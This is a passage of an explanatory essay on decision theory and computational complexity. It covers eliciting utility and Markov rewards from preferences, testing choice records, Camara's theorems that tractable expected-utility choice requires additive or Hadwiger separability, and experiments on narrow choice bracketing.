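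When there are infinitely many options, more answers may not bring the estimate closer to the true utility function, even if a theorem guarantees that the function is unique. Suppose that after k choices, an analyst's estimate is the true utility function divided by k. Each estimate fits every choice observed so far, but as k grows the estimates approach the zero function, which represents indifference between all options. Fixing the unit of utility removes this problem, but an estimate could still behave strangely between the options in the data.

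Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, give conditions that rule out such failures. They consider payments that depend on which state of the world occurs, and assume that the agent prefers an option that pays more in every state. If the payment is certain, for example, the utility of $10.50 must lie between those of $10 and $11. For many standard models of choice under uncertainty, they prove that enough data to recover the preferences is also enough to recover the utility function. They extend the analysis to people who make mistakes, provided that these people are always more likely, by a fixed margin, to choose the better option.

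### Constructing a Markov reward from answers

The Markov Reward Theorem shows that two numbers per transition are enough to store the utility function if preferences over histories satisfy the vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference. An appendix to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives an algorithm for finding these numbers. It needs only the empty history, each transition t on its own, and each transition followed by itself (t·t).

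First, the algorithm sorts these histories by preference. Next, as in the proof of the vNM theorem, it finds each history's indifference point, which is the equally good probability of the best history (with the worst otherwise). One can do this by bisection, which starts with an even chance and then halves the remaining range after each answer. Subtracting the empty history's probability from each of the others gives utilities with u(ε) = 0. The reward for t is u(t), and since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), the discount is

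γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

For the rover whose designer values one drilling as much as four photographs, the best history is drilling twice and the worst is doing nothing.

| History | Probability of drilling twice (otherwise nothing) that is equally good |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| One photograph | 1/6 |
| Two photographs | 1/3 |
| One drilling | 2/3 |
| Two drillings | 1 |

The rewards are 1/6 for a photograph and 2/3 for drilling, which preserves the ratio of one to four. The discounts are (1/3)/(1/6) − 1 = 1 after a photograph and 1/(2/3) − 1 = 1/2 after drilling, as in the original example.

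The appendix gives a running time proportional to M log M for M possible transitions, which treats the number of questions per indifference point as fixed. Bisection takes about 10 answers to locate a probability to within one part in a thousand, and 20 for one part in a million. With 1,000 transitions and the lower precision, sorting and scaling would each take roughly 10,000 answers.

The formula for the discount fails if u(t) = 0, because it then divides zero by zero. Such a transition can still matter by changing the value of what follows. The theorem suggests a remedy, which is to put t before some other transition s with non-zero utility and use

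γ(t) = (u(t·s) − u(t))/u(s).

This adds at most one history per transition. It also helps when u(t) is small but not zero. Suppose u(t) is 0.01, the true discount is 0.9, and each measured utility may be off by 0.001. The original formula can return values from about 0.64 to 1.22. If u(s) is 0.5, the second formula stays between about 0.89 and 0.91. Small errors in the discount still compound over long histories. A discount of 0.99 instead of 1 at every step would reduce the weight of the hundredth reward to about 0.37.

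Human answers are unlikely to be precise enough for plain bisection. Someone who erred independently on 14% of questions, the reversal rate in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, would answer ten in a row correctly only 22% of the time. A late error does little harm, but a wrong first answer confines the search to the wrong half of the range. Repeating questions makes such errors less likely but lengthens the search.

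Temporal γ-indifference keeps the problem small. Without it, each history may need its own indifference point, and 1,000 transitions produce a billion histories of length three. The algorithm assumes the axiom without testing it. If a second hole confirms the findings from the first, so that drilling twice is worth 7 photographs instead of 6, the algorithm returns a discount of 3/4 for drilling. It then values drilling followed by a photograph at 4.75 photographs, although the designer values it at 4.5. Detecting the error would require asking the designer about that history too.

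### Finding a reward for a known environment

Abel and colleagues instead start with a designer who already knows the environment and which policies she finds acceptable. She wants rewards that make those policies optimal and all others worse. Their algorithm either finds such rewards or shows that none exist.

For each policy it considers, the algorithm calculates how often, on average, an agent will take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward. Only the rewards are unknown, so "policy A is better than policy B" becomes a linear inequality. The algorithm then uses linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, to find rewards that make the acceptable policies better than the others by the largest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses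 the task.

Suppose Alice wants Bob to take different actions in the two rooms, and let y₁ and y₂ be the rewards for actions 1 and 2 in the right room. Policies 12 and 11 differ only in that room, so 12 is better only if y₂ > y₁. Policies 21 and 22 also differ only there, so 21 is better only if y₁ > y₂. No rewards satisfy both inequalities.

With 20 states and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion policies, too many to compare one by one. The algorithm compares every acceptable policy only with the unacceptable neighbours of acceptable policies, where neighbours are policies that differ in a single state. Each policy has 40 neighbours. These comparisons are enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, without ever making it worse. On the way from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one, the last unacceptable policy is a neighbour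 of an acceptable policy. It is worse than every acceptable policy but at least as good as the starting policy, so the starting policy is also worse than every acceptable policy.

The algorithm takes polynomial time in the size of its input, but that input includes the list of acceptable policies, which can be enormous. Abel and colleagues give similar algorithms for orders on policies and on histories, and extend them to several environments by combining the constraints from each.

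Restricting the rewards to a finite set of values makes one version of the problem NP-hard. In the proof, a reward of 0 or 1 represents the truth value of a variable. Requiring an action that leads to three states with equal probability to be better than an action with reward 0 forces at least one of the three variables to be true. Finding suitable rewards then means satisfying a logical formula. Allowing any real number as a reward removes this difficulty because linear programming can adjust the rewards continuously.

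### Testing a record of choices

A simple algorithm can quickly check whether a finite record of preferences has a utility function. It first merges options linked by recorded ties, and rejects the record if a merged group contains a strict preference. It then numbers and removes the groups from the bottom up, as in Osborne and Rubinstein's proof, each time taking one that beats no other remaining group. If no such group exists, the record contains a cycle and has no utility function. Once every group has been removed, the numbers form a utility function that fits every recorded comparison. A good implementation takes a few steps per comparison.

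One can also quickly test whether exact choice frequencies fit the Bradley–Terry model by calculating scores from chains of comparisons and checking those scores against the remaining pairs.

It is much harder to test whether choice frequencies could come from a mixture of transitive rankings, the condition that Regenwetter and his coauthors applied to Tversky's gambles. Economists call such a mixture a random utility model. There are n! rankings of n options, and the test must determine whether some weighting of them reproduces the frequencies. Storing the rankings of just 13 options takes about 61 gigabytes. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) prove in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* that the problem is NP-hard.

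There is a shorter list of conditions if the data include choices from every possible menu (a set of options on offer). For three options, the probability that A is ranked last must be

1 − P(A over B) − P(A over C) + P(A chosen from all three).

If A beats each of the others 70% of the time but wins only 30% of choices from all three, this equals −0.1, so no mixture of rankings fits. With n options there are n2ⁿ⁻¹ such conditions, each requiring some probability to be nonnegative. For 25 options, that is about 419 million conditions, compared with 1.6 × 10²⁵ rankings. This is consistent with the hardness result because a record of choices from every menu is itself exponentially large. Real records usually cover only some menus, so an algorithm that uses these conditions must also find suitable probabilities for the missing menus.

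Chang and colleagues use this structure to design algorithms for graphics processors. On a dataset with 25 options, one test that would have taken 57 hours with the best earlier method took 25 minutes. They also tested choices by two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, in about two minutes, whereas earlier methods had not finished after 24 hours. No mixture of rankings fitted either model's choices, though DeepSeek's came closer.

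The new algorithms still store exponentially many numbers. With 32 gigabytes of graphics memory, the one that needs the least memory handles up to 35 options, and the others handle up to 24. When the memory required roughly doubles with each added option, a hundred times as much memory allows only six or seven more options.

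## Complexity proofs: how long it takes to choose by a utility function

A utility function that is short to write down can still take far too long to use. Using it involves evaluating it, which means finding the utility of a given option, and maximising it, which means finding the best option on a menu.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which evaluating even one outcome is hard. Suppose a planner assigns 1 to a road network if some tour visits every town and returns to the start within 500 kilometres, and 0 otherwise. Her preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms, as they would for any function on outcomes. But finding the utility of one network means solving a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. With 20 towns and a road between every pair, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours. Unlike the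 collector who prefers programs that halt, the planner could always get the answer by trying every tour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person could hold such preferences, but that checking them would generally take a great deal of computation.

Choosing can be easy even when evaluating utility is hard. If one proposed network comes with a 480-kilometre tour drawn on it, the planner can pick that network without evaluating the others, because its utility is 1 and no network has a higher one.

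More often, evaluating an option is easy but finding the best one is hard. The shopper with 50 items to take or leave can evaluate any basket immediately, but there are far too many baskets to try them all. If the utility of a basket is the sum of the utilities of its items, she can decide on each item separately, without searching. Under risk, few other utility functions allow such a shortcut.

### Many decisions at once

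In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) models a person who makes n decisions at the same time. An outcome is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the income from each of n assets. Each decision offers her a few lotteries over one of these numbers. In a product menu, she can combine any choice in one decision with any choice in another. The lotteries may be correlated, because they all depend on the same random draw.

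The description of a product menu is much shorter than the list of combinations to search. With 50 decisions and two lotteries in each, the description lists 100 lotteries, but there are 2⁵⁰ ways to choose one from each decision.

The person's choices are tractable if some Turing machine, given the description of any menu, outputs her choice in time that grows at most polynomially with the description's length. The menus must include all product menus and all two-option menus. Her choices are consistent with expected utility if they maximise the expectation of some continuous utility function u on every menu.

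Tractability restricts the pattern of choices across all menus, but not the choice from any single menu. For any finite list of menus, an algorithm can store the best choice from each and look it up, but it can't do this for all menus because there are infinitely many.

Choices from the two-option menus can be used to evaluate utility. If someone can quickly choose between an outcome and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes, repeatedly bisecting the gamble's probability quickly gives the outcome's utility to any chosen precision. Camara uses this to prove that tractable choices consistent with expected utility always come from a utility function that is quick to evaluate. The road planner's choices are therefore intractable in this model, even though her choice is easy when someone shows her a short tour.

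### Symmetric utility functions

A utility function is symmetric if swapping the numbers in an outcome never changes its utility. An investor who cares only about her total income has a symmetric utility function, because a dollar from one asset is as good as a dollar from another.

Camara's first theorem assumes that P ≠ NP. If choices are tractable, symmetric and consistent with expected utility, then the utility function u is additively separable, meaning that u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ). Someone with such a function can look at each decision in isolation, which psychologists call narrow bracketing.

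The investor's utility is f(x₁ + … + xₙ) for some function f, and a function of this form is additively separable only if f is linear. Therefore, if she always maximises expected utility in polynomial time, she must be neutral towards risk.

The hardness depends on risk. If the result of every option is certain and more income is always better, the investor takes the highest income in each decision, whatever f is.

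Additive separability makes maximisation tractable on product menus, provided that u is quick to evaluate, but it does not guarantee tractability on other menus. For example, if the shopper has a budget and each item has its own price and utility, finding the best affordable basket is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard even though her utility function is a sum.

### How a training plan solves a logic puzzle

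The proof of the theorem is a reduction that turns any instance of a known NP-hard problem into a menu whose best option reveals the solution. In the simplest case, u(x) is the largest of the numbers x₁, …, xₙ.

Suppose a clinic employs three nurses, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and each can take one of two training courses. One of six equally likely emergencies will then occur. The clinic needs only one nurse who can handle it, so its utility is the largest xᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if nurse i can handle the emergency and 0 otherwise. In the table, a is true if Ana takes her first course and false if she takes her second, and b and c do the same for Ben and Cleo.

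| Emergency | Who can handle it | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana or Ben, after their first course | a or b |
| 2 | Ana or Cleo, after their first course | a or c |
| 3 | Ben or Cleo, after their first course | b or c |
| 4 | Ana or Ben, after their second course | not a or not b |
| 5 | Ana or Cleo, after their second course | not a or not c |
| 6 | Ben or Cleo, after their second course | not b or not c |

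The probability that the clinic copes is the share of the clauses that are true. The best plans send two nurses to one kind of course and the third to the other, which covers five of the six emergencies. No plan covers all six, because at least two nurses must take the same kind of course, and then nobody can handle the emergency that requires one of those two to have taken the other kind.

Considering each nurse separately does not lead to this plan, because every course covers two emergencies, which gives no reason to prefer one to another. If all three nurses happen to take their first course, the clinic can handle only half the emergencies.

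Any list of two-part clauses can be turned into such a clinic, with one nurse per variable and one emergency per clause. Writing out the menu takes little time. An algorithm that quickly found the best training plan for every clinic would therefore also quickly find the largest number of clauses that can be true together. Finding that number is the MAX 2-SAT problem, which Garey and colleagues proved NP-hard in 1976. Evaluating a given plan, by contrast, only requires going through the list of emergencies once.

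Other utility functions need more careful menus. Suppose an investor values income at (x₁ + … + xₙ)². If the clinic's menu paid her a dollar per trained nurse, a clause with two true parts would be worth 4 and a clause with one true part only 1, so her choice would not count true clauses. Camara corrects this by giving each clause three equally likely states instead of one. Each part of the clause belongs to an asset. In the first state, an asset pays g if its part is true. In the second, the first asset pays 1 if its part is false and the second pays 1 if its part is true. In the third, these roles are swapped. Adding up the squares over the three states gives:

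- 4g² + 2 if both parts are true
- g² + 4 if exactly one part is true
- 2 if neither is true

Setting g² = 2/3 makes the first two totals equal, at 14/3. Every true clause is then worth the same, and more than any false clause, so her best choice again solves MAX 2-SAT. The number g is irrational, but a close enough decimal approximation works too.

The theorem covers all symmetric utility functions, so its proof needs a reduction for every one that is not additively separable. It starts from a simple test. A symmetric u is additively separable exactly when, with the other numbers fixed at any values,

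u(a, a, …) + u(b, b, …) = u(a, b, …) + u(b, a, …)

for all a and b. If u is the square root of total income, for example, taking a = 0 and b = 1 gives about 1.41 on the left and 2 on the right. Camara shows that any such inequality is enough to build menus that encode either MAX 2-SAT or the equally hard problem of making as few clauses true as possible.

### Hadwiger separability

Many preferences are not symmetric. Someone deciding where to live and what to buy may want snow boots in Chicago and more petrol in Los Angeles. Her utility is not additively separable, because the value of each product depends on the place. But she can choose quickly by finding the best purchases for each place and comparing the places. With five places and 20 products to take or leave, this takes about 200 evaluations, although there are more than five million combinations.

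To describe which interactions a tractable chooser can have, Camara calls two decisions i and j separable if u is the sum of a function that ignores xᵢ and a function that ignores xⱼ. A graph of these interactions has a dot for each decision and a line between every two decisions that are not separable. One can simplify the graph by deleting dots or by merging two joined dots into one that keeps the lines of both. The Hadwiger number is the largest number of dots that can remain with every two joined. A ring of ten dots has a Hadwiger number of 3, because merging neighbours shrinks it to a triangle.

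A utility function is Hadwiger separable if the Hadwiger number grows no faster than in proportion to log n, where n is the number of decisions. For the person choosing where to live, every line connects the place to a product, so the Hadwiger number is 2 however many products there are. If a shopper sorts goods into separate groups and only goods within a group interact, the Hadwiger number is at most the size of the largest group. For a symmetric utility function, either no two decisions interact or every pair does. If every pair interacts, the Hadwiger number is n, so a symmetric function is Hadwiger separable only if it is additively separable.

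Camara's second theorem states that if choices are tractable and consistent with expected utility, then u is Hadwiger separable. It applies even if the chooser gets advice, which is extra information of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the menu's description. But it needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, which states that no algorithm can solve the satisfiability problem with three literals per clause in less than exponential time, even with such advice.

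The logarithm comes from the stronger hypothesis. If the Hadwiger number d grew like (log₂ n)², Camara's reduction would let the chooser solve MAX 2-SAT with d variables in time polynomial in n. Since n = 2^√d, that time would be far below exponential in d, which would contradict that hypothesis but not P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP allows hard problems to have algorithms that take more than polynomial but less than exponential time.

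Camara also states a converse, that if u is Hadwiger separable and quick to evaluate, a polynomial-time algorithm with advice can maximise expected utility on product menus. The algorithm, called dynamic choice bracketing, takes the decisions one at a time and records the best choice in each as a function of a few later decisions, just as the person choosing where to live does with her purchases.

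This converse appears to be too strong. Suppose a phone company can put masts on the available points of a triangular grid, and some points are unavailable. Its utility is the number of masts minus the number of neighbouring pairs that both have one. The lines between neighbours do not cross, and a graph without crossing lines has a Hadwiger number of at most 4, so the utility function is Hadwiger separable. But the highest utility equals the size of the largest set of available points with no two neighbours. Finding that set is NP-hard if the available points can form any pattern, because one can lay out hard problems about maps on such a grid. Step-by-step algorithms usually require a stronger condition, small treewidth, which excludes large grids. The example does not affect the second theorem, which gives only a necessary condition. Camara's website lists the paper as under revision for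 the *Journal of Political Economy*, so a later version may state the converse differently.

### The trilemma

If someone's true objective is not Hadwiger separable, she cannot always maximise it quickly. She could instead maximise a simpler utility function, which would keep her choices consistent with expected utility. Camara shows that, for many objectives, the simpler function can be a very poor substitute for the true one.

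Suppose an investor's objective is the square root of her total income, and she chooses between two versions of each of n assets. There are n + 2 equally likely states. The first version of each asset pays $1 in a single state, which is different for each asset. The second version pays $1 in two states, the same two for every asset. If she takes the first version of everything, she almost always gets $1. If she takes the second version of everything, she gets $n in two states and nothing otherwise.

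If a person's choices are tractable, symmetric and consistent with expected utility, her utility function must be additively separable. If she likes income, she always takes the second version because it pays twice as often.

A greedy method does much better. It goes through the assets in order and picks whichever version adds more to the expected objective, given the choices already made and assuming later assets pay nothing. For the first asset, it picks the second version, which is more likely to pay. For the second asset, betting on the shared states again would raise the square root in each only from 1 to about 1.41. Two such gains are worth less than a gain of 1 in a new state, so the method picks the first version of this asset and of every later one.

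| Number of assets | Expected objective, each asset judged separately | Expected objective, greedy method |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.370 | 0.963 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.9999 |

The greedy method makes the best possible choice on this menu. Camara proves that the method achieves at least half of the best expected payoff on every product menu, if the objective is quick to evaluate, never falls as income rises and has diminishing returns.

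No tractable chooser who is consistent with expected utility can guarantee any fixed share of the best payoff for objectives like this one. This also holds without symmetry, because a tractable chooser's utility function has few interactions. One can therefore find a large set of assets that she treats as separable and build the same kind of menu from them. If she dislikes income from some of them, making her choose badly is even easier. The proof assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the satisfiability problem, even with advice. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than the one behind the second theorem.

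For these objectives, choices can therefore have any two of these properties, but not all three: tractability, consistency with expected utility, and a guaranteed fixed share of the best payoff. A chooser with unlimited computation achieves consistency and the guarantee, and the greedy method achieves tractability and the guarantee.

Camara partly answers the concern that this result depends on measuring performance by the worst menu. Any tractable chooser who is consistent with expected utility can also run the greedy method and keep whichever choice has the higher expected objective. The combined method is still tractable, never does worse than the original one on a product menu, and sometimes does much better. But the chooser's preferences then vary with the menu, so a seller might be able to exploit the chooser with a money pump. The trilemma does not compare the loss from such exploitation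 with the loss from acting on the wrong utility function.

### Why shopping records never reveal a hard utility function

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Finding the best bundle a consumer can afford is a hard problem in the worst case, but they prove that if a set of purchases fits some utility function, it also fits one that an algorithm can maximise in polynomial time. Limits on computation therefore have no observable consequences for consumer theory.

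For divisible goods, an older theorem by Afriat shows that if a finite record of prices and purchases fits some utility function that rewards having more, it also fits one that is the minimum of finitely many linear functions. Linear programming can maximise such a function within a budget. The consumer's real utility function might be much more complicated, but her record gives no evidence of that.

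The results are compatible because they answer different questions. Echenique and colleagues ask what a finite record of choices can show, while Camara asks whether one algorithm can choose correctly from every possible menu. A record of 20 shopping trips leaves the analyst free to choose a convenient utility function for trips outside the record. The consumer's bundles are also certain, so the function only has to rank them in the consumer's order of preference. In Camara's model the options are lotteries, and preferences over lotteries determine the utility function except for its zero and unit, which leaves the analyst much less freedom.

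A single choice between lotteries can be informative if one assumes enough about the person's other choices. Suppose an investor prefers a coin toss that decides which of two assets pays $1 to a coin toss that decides whether both pay or neither does. Any symmetric and additively separable utility function would make her indifferent. If her preferences are symmetric and she maximises expected utility on every menu, her choices must therefore be intractable. But an analyst with a finite record of her choices cannot know what she does on every menu, and could equally conclude that she sometimes fails to maximise.

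### Do people decide one thing at a time?

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the participants, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so they have a larger gain and a smaller loss at the same odds.

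This shows that most participants did not combine the two choices correctly, but not that they made each choice separately, because someone choosing separately could give any pair of answers. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) designed three experiments that could refute either account, with about 100 people in each. Participants divided money between risky assets, divided it between two strangers, or bought imaginary fruit that earned them real money according to a formula.

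In one decision, participants had 10 tokens to divide between a first pair of assets and 16 to divide between a second pair. One asset in each pair paid out if a die showed 1 to 3, and the other if it showed 4 to 6. Each token earned $1, except that the 4-to-6 asset in the first pair paid $1.20 per token. Someone who splits both sets of tokens evenly gets $13 or $14, depending on the die. She could get $14 for certain by putting all 10 tokens on the $1.20 asset, 14 of the other 16 on the second pair's 1-to-3 asset, and the last 2 on its 4-to-6 asset.

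To test for narrow bracketing, Ellis and Freeman repeated some parts in different combinations. Someone who brackets narrowly considers each part alone, so they should make the same choice every time it appears. In one comparison, 54 of 99 people divided their tokens in exactly the same way both times.

Across the three experiments, 40% to 43% of people were consistent with narrow bracketing, and 0% to 16% with full integration, which means taking all parts into account. Some models allow more patterns of choice than others and so fit more people by luck. After a correction for this, narrow bracketing best described 74% of people, full integration 13%, and something in between 6%.

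These results fit Camara's prediction of people's behavior but are weak evidence for his explanation, because the full problem was tractable, with only 187 ways to divide the two sets of tokens. People may carry over a habit that suits larger problems, or they may not notice that the parts interact. In follow-up experiments, prompting people to examine both parts made more of them do so but had little effect on their choices. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen enough to combine the parts but did not.

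### Does anyone have to compute the utilities?

Defenders of expected utility can object that this takes the theory too literally. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage compared a person who maximises expected utility to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the angles with complicated formulas. The formulas predict his shots well, even though nobody thinks he does the calculations. The philosopher James Joyce likewise argues that expected utility theory is a standard for evaluating a person's preferences and choices, and does not require her to reach them by calculating expected utilities.

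This is a good answer to some worries about computation, because a person who never uses a utility function has no reason to care whether the one an economist writes down for their preferences is quick or slow to compute.

This argument does not answer Camara's theorems, because they restrict choices rather than calculations. Camara also treats the utility function only as a summary of what a person chooses. If the manager of the clinic always picks the best training plan, by intuition or any other means, we can give her a menu built from a list of clauses and read off the solution to MAX 2-SAT from her choice. If she could choose quickly for every list, she would be quickly solving a problem for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The billiard player's shots don't require solving such a hard problem, since a computer can easily calculate the path of a ball.

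The same reply answers the objection that people are not Turing machines. Camara points out in *Tractable Choice* that the theorems only require that people cannot solve these problems efficiently. Finding someone who could would be a more important discovery than anything in the theory of choice.

A weaker version of the objection is consistent with the theorems. According to Grantome's summary of a research proposal on the subject, an empirical view of a model requires only that it explain the observed behaviour, not that people follow it. The billiard formulas are useful even though the player misses some shots. An economist can similarly say that people approximately maximise expected utility on the menus they usually meet, but she has to give up the claim that their choices satisfy the axioms for all lotteries.

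### Hard in the worst case, easy in most

How much the theorems matter for ordinary choices depends on how often hard menus occur. An algorithm may still solve most practical cases quickly, as with the travelling salesman problem.

Camara replies that worst cases matter because of how economists define rationality, not because of how computer scientists define tractability. Suppose an algorithm finds the best option within a minute on 99% of menus but takes a year on the rest. A sensible person would stop it after a minute and settle for a worse option on those menus. Her choices are tractable, but they don't meet the standard definition of rationality, which requires maximising expected utility on every menu. Camara concludes that the definition should be more flexible. The criticism is fair, but in making it Camara also concedes that someone can come very close to maximising expected utility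 and still choose quickly.

Some restrictions eliminate the hard cases. For example, an investor might value a total income of G at 1 − 2⁻ᴳ. This function is not additively separable, so maximising its expectation on all product menus is NP-hard. But if the assets are independent of one another, the expected value of 2⁻ᴳ is the product of the expected values of 2⁻ᵍ for each asset's income g. She can minimise this product by minimising each asset's factor separately. The hardness proof relies on menus with intricate correlations, like those between the nurses' courses, which cannot occur when the assets are independent.

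The theorems also do not establish how large a menu must be before choosing from it becomes difficult. Twenty decisions with two options each have about a million combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. Sixty such decisions have more than 10¹⁸, but a clever method may still find the best combination on a typical menu without checking them all. Ten decisions may already be too many for a person without a computer, who could be unable to carry out even a polynomial-time method.

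We may therefore learn more about people from which instances of a problem are hard than from whether the problem is NP-hard. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reports that complexity theory also identifies the harder instances of a problem, and that people's performance and effort appear to vary with this difficulty. However, people do not seem to decide in advance how much effort a hard choice deserves. Early neural signals did not correlate with measures of an instance's difficulty, which suggests that people discover how hard it is only by working on it.

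These distinctions matter for inferring preferences from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that if people use their limited computing resources sensibly, utility functions that are intractable to evaluate or maximise are less plausible descriptions of what they want. This seems right for the road planner if she regularly has to compare networks with many towns. But applying the argument to every utility function that is NP-hard to maximise would be a mistake, because it would rule out the utility function of an investor who dislikes risk. She may value her income that way and choose imperfectly when the menu is too complicated.
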